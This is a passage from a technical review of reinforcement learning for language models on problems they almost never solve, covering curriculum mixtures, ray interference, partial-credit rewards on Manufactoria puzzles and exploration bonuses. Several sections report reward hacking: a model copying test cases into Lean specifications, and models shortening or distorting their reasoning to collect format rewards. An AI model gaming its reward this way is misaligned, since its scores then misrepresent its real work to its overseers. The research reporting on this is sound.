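A more capable prover should remove this obstacle, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained two. One was trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes and scored about 65% on the hard graphs. The other was trained on an equal mixture of these and hard graphs and scored about 85%. With these provers, about 50% and 60% of the step advantages were non-zero, respectively, but the model in training still solved no hard graphs. Its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

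Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from the model in training. A step that improves a capable helper's chances may not help a model that can't finish the solution from there. Noise may also have contributed, because three continuations give only a rough estimate of a helper's success rate. If a helper succeeds 65% of the time both before and after a step, two such estimates will still differ about two times in three, so a step that made no difference will often get a non-zero step advantage. If each continuation is instead the best of four attempts, the same helper succeeds more than 98% of the time, and its results hardly distinguish good steps from bad ones.

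Best-of-N-aware training, the fourth method, aims for at least one correct answer among N attempts, in the hope of making the attempts more varied. If the model fails with probability f, the method weights successes and failures by

success: N f^(N−1) / (1 − f^N)

failure: N (1 − f^(N−1)) / (1 − f^N)

With N = 8 and a failure rate of 99.9%, a success would have a weight of about 1,000 and a failure a weight of about 7. When there are no successes, only the failure weight has any effect, and it just pushes the model away from its failed attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh capped both weights at 3, but this did not solve the problem.

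They also tried the method on graphs with five branches of five nodes, which plain Dr. GRPO learns. With a weak KL penalty, responses quickly grew longer and began repeating the same characters. A penalty that started strong and then weakened kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

Faulty code could have caused these failures, especially since official implementations were not available for all the methods. The control task was a graph with three branches of three nodes. The starting model solved it about 20% of the time, so about two thirds of groups of five attempts would contain both successes and failures. All four methods learned the task, and VinePPO needed fewer steps than Dr. GRPO. This makes a gross programming error unlikely, but it doesn't establish that each method had the best settings for much lower success rates.

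### Which smaller graphs help

Prakash and Buvanesh then kept using Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data. When half the graphs were hard and half were easier ones with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard ones.

The first helper reached about 65% on the hard graphs after training only on the smaller ones, which suggests that most of this gain needed no reward from a hard graph. At 65%, about 88% of groups of five attempts contain both a success and a failure, which is plenty for ordinary training.

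Two other mixtures failed, one with added graphs that had two branches of five nodes and one with added graphs that had five branches of two nodes. In both, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the mixture but not the hard half.

The model's written reasoning gives some idea of why. After training on two-branch graphs, it often explored two branches and then answered. That is enough when there are only two branches, but it misses most of a graph with ten. This habit is probably not the whole explanation, because a model that could reliably follow a ten-node branch and tried two at random would find the destination about a fifth of the time, which is often enough for Dr. GRPO to learn from. The model may therefore also not have learned to follow long branches from the two-branch graphs.

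In a two-node branch, the centre connects directly to the destination, so the model only has to find the edge that contains both. It never needs to follow a chain or return from a dead end. After training on this mixture, it showed no sign of backtracking on the larger graphs.

When the training set contained equal parts of all four kinds of graph, the training reward reached 1.0 and the model solved the hard graphs. The two unhelpful kinds did no lasting damage once the useful kind was present. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore recommend including every available difficulty, since it is hard to know in advance which one will help. This uses some extra computing time, because each added kind takes up a share of the attempts.

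Their explanation is that reinforcement learning on the smaller graphs turns long sequences of tokens into reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end and then trying the next. Searching over a few skills is much easier than searching over all possible token sequences, so the model has a realistic chance of finding a complete solution. They caution that the skill names are human descriptions of whatever the training has reinforced.

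The study covers one small model and one puzzle, and by design it excludes other ways of getting a first success. In an earlier blog post, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) mention that supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions helped on this puzzle too.

### The opposite result in mathematics

In their paper on POPE, Qu and colleagues tried a similar mixture with competition mathematics. They collected 256 hard problems, each of which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. They trained the model either on these problems alone or on a mix of these and easy problems that it solved about 30% of the time. The table shows its scores on the hard training problems and on AIME 2025, a competition that was not in the training set.

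| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard + 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard + about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |

Adding easy problems improved the AIME score but reduced the gains on the hard set. The mixed run with 256 easy problems made faster progress on the hard set at first, then levelled off below the run on hard problems alone. When the added problems were easier still, with a starting success rate of about 60%, the model learned to solve even fewer of the hard ones.

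Although the model had failed every hard problem 128 times, new samples solved 7.4% of them within 16 attempts, as the first row of the table shows. Some success rates were therefore low but not zero, so training on the hard problems alone had a few successes to build on. On the star graph, that training achieved nothing, so any transfer from easier problems was an improvement. In mathematics, adding easy problems had to improve on a method that already worked, and all the mixed runs still finished well above the starting model.

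Part of the loss may also be due to dilution. With 32 problems per step for 1,000 steps, a run on the hard set alone trains on each problem about 125 times. If the mixed runs were equally long, each hard problem came up about 62 times with 256 easy problems in the mixture and about 25 times with 1,000. The model then had less time to turn an occasional success into a reliable one. This would fit the last two rows, in which pass@1 falls sharply while pass@16 hardly changes. Dilution doesn't explain the plateau as well, since a model that was only learning more slowly should have kept improving.

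Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found a similar pattern with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They divided problems from the MATH dataset by difficulty and trained separate models on different parts. The starting model's pass@128 on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, was 68.8%. It rose to 69.9% after training on hard problems, but fell to 67.9% after training on the full mixture and 66.4% after training on easy problems. These differences are small, but on problems the starting model had never solved, training only on hard problems steadily raised pass@128, and by much more than training on the full mixture did.

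But the hard-only models gradually forgot easier problems. When Nguyen and colleagues extended training from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell even as the model solved more of the previously unsolved problems. Their hard set excluded problems that remained unsolved after training, so the experiment provides little evidence about problems with a success rate of exactly zero.

### Ray interference

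To see why easy problems might slow progress on hard ones, Qu and colleagues reduced the training set to one easy and one hard problem. When they trained on the hard problem alone, the reward usually stayed at zero until a lucky success, after which the success rate rose quickly. When they added an unrelated easy problem, the model soon mastered it but took much longer to learn the hard one.

They repeated the experiment with an easy problem on a related subject. They measured relatedness by comparing the starting model's embeddings of the two problems, the lists of numbers it uses to represent their text. The related easy problem was less harmful than the unrelated one. Difficulty can't explain this, because the two easy problems had similar starting success rates. The paper is inconsistent about whether the related problem helped. The main text describes slightly faster learning than with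 the hard problem alone, while a figure caption describes much slower learning. Luck could also have affected the results, because the experiment was small and the wait for a first success varies between runs by about as much as its average length.

Qu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to ray interference. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) described this effect in reinforcement learning before the method became common for language models. The effect requires that improving on one task makes another worse, and that a task provides less to learn from when performance on it is poor. Correctness rewards satisfy the second condition, because rare successes mean small updates.

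The smallest example has two situations and two actions. The first action is right in the first situation, and the second action is right in the second. The policy has separate parameters for each situation, plus one shared parameter that favours one action over the other in both. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two success rates, and write g₁ = p₁(1 − p₁) and g₂ = p₂(1 − p₂). With a learning rate of 1, policy gradient on both situations together gives

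dp₁/dt = 2g₁² − g₁g₂

dp₂/dt = 2g₂² − g₁g₂

The first term in each line is what the policy learns from its successes in that situation. The second is the damage done through the shared parameter. If p₁ is small, g₁² is much smaller than g₁g₂, so p₁ falls while p₂ rises.

Suppose p₁ starts at 1% and p₂ at 30%. If the policy trained on the first situation alone, p₁ would take about 54 units of time to reach 50%. When the policy trains on both, p₁ first drops to about 0.03%. It recovers only once p₂ is so close to 100% that g₂ is nearly zero, and it takes roughly 3,500 units to reach 50%. Both situations receive full-sized updates throughout, so dilution does not contribute to this delay.

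The plateau disappears if either condition is removed. If the situations share no parameters, they don't conflict. Supervised learning leaves the conflict in place, but its updates are not small when the success rate is low, so Schaul and colleagues find no plateau there either. They also simulated larger versions with up to eight conflicting situations. The policy learned the last few one at a time, and each plateau was much longer than the one before.

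If improving on one task also improves the other, as on the star graph, the interference term changes sign and speeds up learning. Ray interference is therefore not a general argument against training on easy problems.

Qu and colleagues infer conflict between mathematics problems from the shape of their training curves. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) provides more direct evidence by tracking how updates on some problems affect the probability of correct solutions to others. Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy but made some correct solutions to other problems less likely, and this interference correlated strongly with the fall in pass@k. Ray interference would predict this correlation, but it doesn't prove that interference caused the fall.

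### Whether the results fit together

The best explanation for the difference is that easy problems help when they teach a procedure the hard ones also need. Smaller star graphs of the right kind require the same search as large ones. But two competition problems may share only algebra and the format of the answer, and Qu and colleagues chose their easy problems by success rate, regardless of how they are solved.

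*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) provides similar evidence from mathematics. It starts from problems that a model failed 64 times and rewrites them in easier formats with the same underlying solution, so the easy and hard versions differ in little besides format. The model solved more of the problems in the easier formats, and after fine-tuning on its own correct responses, it also did better on the original versions.

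By contrast, lessons from one mathematics problem seem to help little with another. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) gave models written lessons from 64 problems in the DAPO collection while they worked on 250 others. The lessons did not improve accuracy. Similar lessons helped a great deal in text games, where different maps share the same hidden rules. The experiment tested written advice, so it is only indirect evidence about changes to a model's parameters.

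Transfer also varies between subjects when training does change the parameters. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) measured how training on the hardest level of a task affects performance on the easier levels. The benefit was strong in Sudoku and much weaker in iGSM (artificial arithmetic problems) and KodCode (programming problems). A model with no successes needs transfer in the other direction, from easier levels to harder ones, but the result shows that difficulty levels of one task don't necessarily share much.

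Practice that teaches a shared skill can also teach a harmful habit, as with the two-branch graphs. *Gym-V* (2026), which trains models on visual puzzles and games, found that transfer was often worst when training taught a default strategy that worked in one environment but was wrong in another. For example, practice on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, lowered performance on the number-sliding game 2048.

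The size of the gap in difficulty seems to matter less than whether the easy and hard problems share a procedure, though the two are hard to separate. Huang, Wen and colleagues proved for their simplified task that closely spaced difficulties let progress pass smoothly from one level to the next. The mathematics mixtures lacked this spacing because they combined problems solved 30% or 60% of the time with problems solved almost never. But the star-graph mixture also had a wide gap, between graphs with 20 edges and graphs with 90, and transfer was still strong.

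None of these studies varied relatedness and difficulty independently on a large set of problems, so the explanation is plausible but untested. It also gives little help in choosing data beforehand. For the star graph, researchers learned why two-branch graphs fail only by reading the model's responses afterwards. A developer can avoid guessing by training on the easier problems alone for a while and then sampling the hard ones again. On the star graph, this check would have shown success on the hard problems rising from zero to about 65%.

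### Adding tasks in stages

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, used this kind of check to train Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. At each turn, the model receives camera images, reasons in text and specifies the next position of a robot's gripper. An episode earns 1 if the simulator reports success and 0 otherwise, and the training system discards groups of episodes whose rewards are all equal.

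Most of the practice took place in LIBERO, a simulated set of 40 robot-arm tasks divided into four suites, one of which, LIBERO-Long, has longer tasks. The starting model succeeded in about 2% of episodes on the three shorter suites and 0.4% on LIBERO-Long. If every task in a suite had that suite's average success rate, a group of eight episodes would include both a success and a failure 15% of the time on the shorter suites and 3% of the time on LIBERO-Long.

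In the first stage, the model trained for 148 steps on only the three shorter suites, and its success rate on them rose to about 70%. By then it succeeded in 39.0% of LIBERO-Long episodes without having trained on any. At that rate, about 98% of groups of eight episodes would contain both a success and a failure. In the second stage, Tang and colleagues added LIBERO-Long to the training set, and the model's success rate on it reached 53.2% by step 225. Its success rate across all of LIBERO was then 74.4%, compared with 1.6% for the starting model.

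The third stage moved to RoboDojo, another simulator with a two-armed robot. Tang and colleagues sampled its tasks with the model from the second stage and chose the two that gave the strongest training signal, which were picking up an object and pushing blocks into a row. Transfer from LIBERO had raised success from 10.7% to 39.9% on the pickup task, but only from 13.0% to 17.0% on the block task. After 115 more training steps, the success rates were 71.2% and 78.8%. The final model completed 18 of 30 trials of these two tasks on a real two-armed robot that it had never trained on, while the starting model completed none.

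This is strong evidence of transfer to tasks the model almost never solved at the start, but weaker evidence that the order of the stages mattered. Tang and colleagues argue that the model could hardly have learned LIBERO-Long directly, but they base this on its low starting success rate there. Training on all four suites from the beginning might also have worked, as training on every graph size did for the star-graph puzzle. Staging would still have avoided running long episodes that nearly always failed.

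Results from other agents suggest that training on a single mixture of easier and harder tasks can be enough. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) sorted 128 tasks by the model's success in 64 trials before training. On the 40 tasks with no success, plain GRPO reached a 34.4% success rate after 120 steps, and the paper's method reached 70.6%. Some of those 40 tasks probably had low but non-zero success rates at the start, so transfer from the other tasks may account for only part of the rise.

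If a program can generate the problems, it can also adjust their difficulty during training. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) defines a level by the generator's settings, such as how many numbers a Countdown puzzle contains and how large they are. Each problem's score is 1 minus the model's success rate on it, or 0 if the model never solves it. A problem solved once in eight attempts scores 0.875, and one solved every time scores 0. Training concentrates on levels with high average scores and makes small random changes to their settings, some of which produce slightly harder levels.

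Schaul and colleagues warned that choosing tasks by recent progress can strengthen ray interference, because tasks already improving get even more of the training. Scoring never-solved problems at 0 carries a similar risk. Faro and colleagues reduce it by replacing some of the chosen levels with random ones and revisiting levels that have not been used for a while. If practice elsewhere has made a formerly impossible level solvable, revisiting it can reveal this. On a task called DICE, their method scored 71.8 and the baselines, which had stopped improving earlier in the run, scored 33.3.

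## Partial credit for programs that solve Manufactoria puzzles

Training on easier problems works only if someone can find problems that share a procedure with the hard ones. Another option is to change the reward on the hard problems so that some failed attempts receive a higher reward than others. Programming suits this approach because developers usually check a program against many tests. The correctness reward is 1 only if the program passes them all, but the share of tests passed is a dense reward that needs no extra computation.

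Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried partial credit on Manufactoria puzzles for which a four-billion-parameter model had never written a working program. Partial credit alone produced almost no complete solutions, but following it with the correctness reward raised the success rate from zero to about 100%. The puzzles come from DELTA, a set of programming problems they built to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do before.

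### The puzzle and its language

Manufactoria is a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape, a string of colours such as BRRB (blue, red, red, blue). A factory has two kinds of working node. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour. A painter adds a colour at the back. The factory accepts a robot by sending it to the END node and rejects it by sending it to NONE or letting it circle forever. In a blog post, Sun and colleagues compare the factory to a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, that can read only at the left end of its tape and write only at the right.

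Sun and colleagues replaced the original game's grid with a small text language of their own, so no model could have seen programs in it during pre-training. Players' solutions to the original game survived only as images on old websites, and the puzzles in DELTA are also new. The prompt explains the whole language and includes a short example. The computer science behind the puzzles is more familiar, since many of the factories amount to finite-state machines, a textbook topic.

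DELTA contains 14 families of Manufactoria puzzles. In the HAS family, the factory must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given run of colours, such as RYY. The family has 742 training problems and 100 test problems. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of them in 128 attempts at each.

### What two failed programs earn

In one failed attempt, the starting model tried to detect BRRR. It planned a finite-state machine that would track how much of the pattern it had seen, which is the right idea. But its program rejects the robot as soon as a colour breaks the pattern, so it can accept only tapes that begin with BRRR. The model checked the program and wrongly concluded that it accepts BBRRR. The printed program also omits the keyword that declares each node to be a puller, so it might not have run.

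Suppose the keyword is restored, and a second program for the same puzzle keeps scanning after a mismatch. The second program has a subtler fault. When a B interrupts a partial match, it starts again from nothing, even though that B could begin a new match. The table shows how both programs would do on eight illustrative tests, along with a useless program that accepts every robot.

| Tape | Correct verdict | Checks only the start | Forgets the interrupting B | Accepts everything |
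|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRRR | accept | pass | pass | pass |
| BRRRB | accept | pass | pass | pass |
| RBRRR | accept | fail | pass | pass |
| RRBRRRB | accept | fail | pass | pass |
| BBRRR | accept | fail | fail | pass |
| BRR | reject | pass | pass | fail |
| RRRB | reject | pass | pass | fail |
| (empty) | reject | pass | pass | fail |
| **Partial credit** | | **5/8** | **7/8** | **5/8** |
| **Correctness reward** | | **0** | **0** | **0** |

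A group made up of these programs produces no update under the correctness reward. With partial credit, one scanning program in a group with fifteen start-only programs gets an advantage of +3.87, and each of the others gets −0.26. One full solution and fifteen failures would get the same advantages under the correctness reward, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between rewards.

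The last column shows a weakness of partial credit. A program that accepts every input gets as much credit as the start-only program, although it has made no progress towards detecting the pattern. The mix of tests determines which failed programs look promising.

After training, the model solved the BRRR puzzle with a program that returns to the correct partial match after every mismatch. The program never explicitly rejects a tape. If a tape lacks the pattern, its colours run out and the robot circles between two nodes forever, which the rules count as a rejection.

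### From partial credit to the strict reward

Training used GRPO without a KL penalty. Each step sampled 16 programs for each of 48 problems, or 768 programs in total. A thousand steps took about three days on 16 H100 GPUs.

When Sun and colleagues trained with the correctness reward from the start, the model learned nothing, as expected when every attempt in a group fails. When they rewarded the share of tests passed, the average reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, but the model produced almost no full solutions.

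After this warm-up, the model's training switched to the correctness reward. For about 450 further steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. The success rate then rose sharply, and the trained model solved the whole HAS test set.

The warm-up made full solutions slightly less rare. The paper gives their rate at the end of partial-credit training as below 0.01% in one place and below 1% in another. The two figures would agree if the first were meant as the fraction 0.01, which equals 1%. The difference matters for the next stage because, with 768 programs per step, a full solution would appear about once every 13 steps at a rate of 0.01%, compared with nearly four times per step at 0.5%.

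Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, which originally described small networks that memorise their training examples and only much later begin to generalise. In DELTA, the training reward itself jumps. They describe the long plateau as exploration that ends when the model discovers the key strategy. But the equation for a rare success under policy gradient also produces a plateau and a jump, without any moment of discovery. Even at a constant success rate of 0.1%, 450 steps would yield about 340 groups with both a success and a failure, so the model had something to learn from while its curve looked flat. Plotting the success rate on a logarithmic scale could help distinguish the two explanations, since gradual reinforcement would appear as a steady climb through the plateau.

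### Attempts to shorten the plateau

To make better use of successes as rare as one in a thousand attempts, Sun and colleagues tried experience replay. They stored successful responses and, when the same problem came up again, added as many as three of the most recent ones to the group of responses for that problem. The jump came earlier than without replay, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. They suspect that the stored responses had become off-policy because an older version of the model had written them. Replay also requires a success to store, so it could not have replaced the warm-up.

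They also added feedback during generation to the replay run. When the model finished a program, the system replaced the end-of-response token with a report on the failed tests and let the model continue once. This also made the jump happen earlier, but it made training less stable. After the report, the model often submitted the same wrong program again.

Training first on other puzzle families could replace partial credit, if the families were well chosen. The model started with basic puzzles, such as accepting tapes that start with BR, then trained on one of two intermediate families before moving to HAS. In REGEX, the program must check whether a tape matches a pattern, such as one or more copies of RBR followed by an optional B. In COMPR, it must treat the tape as a binary number and check whether it is at least some value, such as 13. The model mastered HAS almost completely after training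 on REGEX, but its success rate on HAS stayed low after COMPR.

The two intermediate families were about equally difficult for the four language models that Sun and colleagues used to grade them. REGEX and HAS both involve matching patterns, while COMPR involves arithmetic, so this supports the explanation that easier problems help when they teach a procedure the hard ones need. The comparison covers only one pair of families, but it holds difficulty roughly constant, unlike the star-graph and competition-mathematics experiments.

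### Where the method failed and where it was repeated

Partial credit did not help with every puzzle family. In PREPEND, the factory must put a given string, such as BR, at the start of the tape. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, but the rate of full solutions stayed at zero.

The puzzle is awkward because painters can write only at the back of the tape. One solution is to paint a marker followed by BR, then move each colour from the front to the back until the marker reaches the front. A program without this trick can still pass a few easy tests, such as the empty tape, where painting BR is enough. Partial credit for such programs gives little guidance towards using a marker, which may explain why the reward stopped rising.

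The sudden jump appeared in three other runs. Two used the same Qwen model, one on REGEX and the other on BouncingSim, a set of problems about simulating bouncing objects. The third used Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, on HAS. These runs show that the jump is not limited to one model or one puzzle. The two Qwen runs are weaker evidence about learning from a zero success rate, because the model already solved some REGEX and BouncingSim problems before training. On REGEX, a warm-up of 100 steps still made learning faster and steadier than using the correctness reward throughout.

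In the REGEX run, after the model had reached a high success rate, continued training made its performance collapse. Sun and colleagues recommend stopping early or stabilising training once the model has settled on good solutions.

### How far the new skill transfers

Sun and colleagues tested transfer on BouncingSim. Each problem describes polygons moving inside polygonal containers, and the model must write a program that predicts their positions at a given time. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 300 steps on 6,000 basic problems from six families: rotating objects, rotating containers, moving containers, gravity, several containers and several objects. Because the model could already solve a few of these problems, they used the correctness reward without a warm-up. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200.

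On new problems of the same difficulty, the trained model succeeded 70–85% of the time, depending on the family. The rate fell to 50–75% at the next level, which had tighter containers and faster objects, then to 15–50%, and finally to single digits. The model also solved 60–70% of scenes that combined two families it had practised separately, such as a container that both rotates and moves, up from nearly none before training. Sun and colleagues note that combining two pieces of simulation code may be easier than combining two lines of mathematical argument.

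Success stayed near zero on scenes where an object bounces back and forth in a perfectly regular cycle. The paper interprets this as a failure to discover a qualitatively new solution. But these scenes obey the same physics as the others, so a sufficiently accurate general simulator should handle them too. The result may instead mean that the model's simulators were less general than their scores on ordinary scenes suggest.

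### New abilities or more reliable old ones

DELTA was a response to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new solutions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on correctness rewards. According to Sun and colleagues, it found that the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models equalled or overtook them when both had many attempts. On this view, training makes solutions that the base model could already find more likely, but adds no new ones. *ProRL* (2025) reported the opposite for prolonged training, with the clearest gains on tasks that the base model did badly, such as puzzles about two-dimensional shapes made of letters.

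The usual test of whether training has given a model new capacity is to compare its pass@k with the base model's for large k. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a model has gained capacity if it can solve problems that the base model missed with the same large number of attempts. If only pass@1 rises, training has mainly redistributed probability among solutions the base model could already find.

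Newer results are mixed. Verma trained Qwen3-14B and saw pass@1 rise by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. If the test had 30 problems, which would fit those percentages, the fall would be from 20 problems solved to 19. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described the question as open, and cited evidence that base models already backtrack and check their own work.

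Some of the disagreement may come from averaging over different kinds of problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how well the base model does on them and attributes falling pass@k to those at the boundary, which the model solves only occasionally. Training can commit the model to its usual wrong approach and eliminate the rare right one. On problems out of the base model's reach, pass@k is already so low that it can't fall much. A training run could therefore teach the model to solve HAS while reducing the range of other problems it can solve.

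DELTA makes a good case that the model gained a new ability in one sense. The language was new, the test problems were not in the training set, and the model went from no successes to nearly complete success. But the failed BRRR program shows that the starting model could already outline how a finite-state machine should track a pattern. Training may have taught it to write that method in an unfamiliar language and to handle mismatches correctly, which would be a new combination of existing skills rather than a new algorithm.

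Combining skills can still be a substantial gain. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2026 ICLR conference paper, first taught models individual functions, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to apply one function to the output of another. The models could then handle longer chains of functions than they had practised. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model had already learned that task's basic operations. Training on the same data by next-token prediction produced neither effect.

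### What 128 failures prove

A model that fails 128 times on one problem could still have a success rate of up to about 2.3% on it. But if the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems in the HAS family, it failed 12,800 times, which puts its average success rate across the family below about 0.023% at 95% confidence. Training then raised that average by a factor of more than 4,000.

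The failed strict-reward run adds some evidence that the true success rate was below 0.023%. At that rate, 768 attempts per step would have produced about one success every six steps on average, so the model would have had occasional successes to reinforce.

Repeated failures cannot show that the success rate is exactly zero, because a language model gives some probability to every possible token at each step, and therefore to every program that fits within the length limit. If sharpening means raising any probability that is already above zero, then all reinforcement learning is sharpening and there is nothing to dispute. The practical question is whether the starting model would find the solution in a feasible number of attempts.

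Researchers can also take correct programs from the trained model and calculate how likely the starting model is to produce them. This can reveal probabilities far too small to detect by sampling. However, the probability of one correct response is only a lower limit on the success rate, because the model could express the same solution in many other ways.

### A comparison with 256 attempts

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test of the sharpening view. Its models read a description of a programming problem and write a formal specification in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The specification states which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct for them. To count as a success, it must compile, pass tests and be accepted by other language models acting as judges.

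They first fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 19,492 examples and then applied reinforcement learning with partial credit. On 300 test problems, pass@1 rose from 18.7% after fine-tuning to 65.7% after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model solved 85.7% of the problems with 256 attempts at each, while the final model solved 88.2% with only eight. When both had 256 attempts, the final model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model did not, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved. Both solved 256 problems, and neither solved the remaining 10.

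Doubling the fine-tuned model's attempts from 128 to 256 raised its score by 2.7 percentage points, or about eight problems. Those eight and 43 others had a measured pass@128 of zero, so the extra 128 attempts solved nearly one in six of the problems that had seemed impossible. Even more attempts would probably have solved some of the 33.

The comparison also starts from the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning had damaged some of the original model's abilities. Its score on AIME 2025 fell from 84.1% to 31.0%, then rose to 69.3% after reinforcement learning on specifications and code, with no competition mathematics in the training data. Some of the improvement on specifications may also have come from recovering general reasoning that fine-tuning had suppressed. The result is strong evidence that the fine-tuned model could not match the final one by trying a few hundred times, but it does not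 establish how much of the ability was new to the original model.

### When partial credit misleads

Partial credit can reinforce near misses more than full solutions. Suppose a group of sixteen programs contains one full solution, ten near misses that pass seven of eight tests, and five poor programs that pass three. The average reward is about 0.73. The full solution beats it by 0.27 and each near miss by 0.15, so the ten near misses together receive more than five times as much reinforcement as the solution. The correctness reward reinforces only the full solution. This may be why partial credit levelled off on HAS and why switching to the strict reward helped. The example is also a small-scale version of the danger in the theorem on graded rewards, where a good but imperfect response crowds out the best one.

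Wang and colleagues kept partial credit throughout training but chose its values to limit this effect. Their reward depends on the first check that a specification fails. A specification that doesn't compile earns 0.1, one that fails the tests earns 0.2, one that falls short on overall quality earns 0.4, and one that passes everything earns 1. For the 27-billion-parameter model, 37% of groups on the specification task had no success, but the partial rewards still differed within 88% of those groups. None of the three comparison variants used a purely right-or-wrong reward, so partial credit's contribution to the final score is unknown.

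The order of the values matters as well as their size. Some specifications restated an algorithm for computing the answer, which defeats the purpose of a specification. These passed the tests, but Wang and colleagues gave them 0.1, less than a genuine attempt that failed the tests. They recalculated the advantages from recorded attempts and found that a value of 0.3 would have rewarded this shortcut in groups without a full success.

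In a related task, where the model writes the program itself, correct but slow programs earned a reward of 0.5. This partial credit helped the 27-billion-parameter model progress to fast programs. Slow programs grew to 67.4% of its correct programs during training, then fell to 0.4% as faster ones appeared in the same groups and raised the average reward. The 9-billion-parameter model found fast programs less often, so slow ones kept a positive advantage in most groups. Training therefore kept reinforcing them, and they still made up 30.4% of its correct programs at the end.

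A specification can pass the tests without being a good one. Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller model without the judges, giving full reward to anything that passed the tests. The training reward rose steadily, and by steps 141–150 the training system was accepting 84.7% of the model's specifications. But true pass@1 had fallen from 35.8% at step 100 to 20.0%, because the model had learned to copy the given test cases into the specification or otherwise restate the answer.

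Rewards for the form of the reasoning can do worse. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 extra reward functions for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 steps with each one, alongside three basic rewards for format and correctness. The basic rewards alone gave an accuracy of 43.8%. The best extra reward, which rewarded writing at least three lines of reasoning, raised this to 64.9%, but three others made training fail.

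One of the three rewarded reasoning between 100 and 400 characters long and penalised any other length. The model cut its reasoning short on harder problems, and accuracy fell to 9.4%. Another penalised reasoning that contained the correct answer, to discourage copying. The model learned to avoid the correct answer while reasoning and then guessed, and accuracy was 5.5%.

Ahmadi and colleagues blame penalties that apply whether or not the answer is correct. That explanation fits these two rewards but not the most destructive one, which gave a bonus only for correct answers. The bonus was largest when the reasoning was no longer than 30 words, so the model almost entirely stopped reasoning and gave arbitrary numbers, and its accuracy fell to 3.0%.

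## Exploration bonuses on mathematics problems

A program can check the final answer to a competition mathematics problem, but unlike a test suite for code, it can't show whether one wrong solution came closer than another. An exploration bonus avoids this problem by rewarding attempts for being varied or unfamiliar. It doesn't require reference solutions or easier problems, and it can provide a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails, by giving those attempts different rewards.

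Researchers developed exploration bonuses for video games and simulated robots, where they often helped. On mathematics problems that a language model had failed 128 times in a row, the model solved no more when trained with an entropy bonus than when trained without one. Most of the reported gains come from models that could already solve many of the problems they were given.

### Three ways to measure exploration

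The oldest measure is entropy. At each position in a response, the policy gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability π(v), and the entropy at that position is

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

The entropy H of the model's next-token distribution is 0 when one token has probability 1 and highest when all tokens are equally likely. An entropy bonus is a term added to the training objective. It equals β times the average of H over the response, where β sets the strength of the bonus.

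A second kind compares whole responses inside the model. While a language model reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, average the last layer's hidden states over a response to get a single vector h, and subtract the group's average vector from it. The bonus for response i is

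b_i = h_iᵀ M⁻¹ h_i, with M = λI + Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ

The matrix M records which directions the group's vectors already cover, and the small term λI ensures that M has an inverse. The bonus is close to 0 for a response that resembles many others in its group and close to 1 for one that is unlike the others.

Random network distillation measures novelty by prediction error. A small network f* has random weights that never change. A second network f trains to reproduce the outputs of f* on everything the policy has produced so far. The bonus is the remaining error,

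b = ‖f(h) − f*(h)‖²

which is small for familiar inputs and large for unfamiliar ones. The outputs of f* mean nothing in themselves. They only give f something that it has to learn case by case. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced the method and illustrated it on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare. Its memory covers the whole training run, whereas the bonus used by Tuyls and colleagues compares a response only with the rest of its group.

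Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and all are wrong. Attempts A, B and C use the same algebraic substitution. Attempt D uses a geometric argument that the model has often tried earlier in training. Attempt E turns into random words. Let the vectors be (1, 1) for A, B and C, (−3, 0) for D and (0, −3) for E. With λ = 1, the representation bonus is 20/160 for each of A, B and C and 117/160 for each of D and E. The values in the other two columns are invented but typical.

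| Attempt | Average entropy | Representation bonus | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
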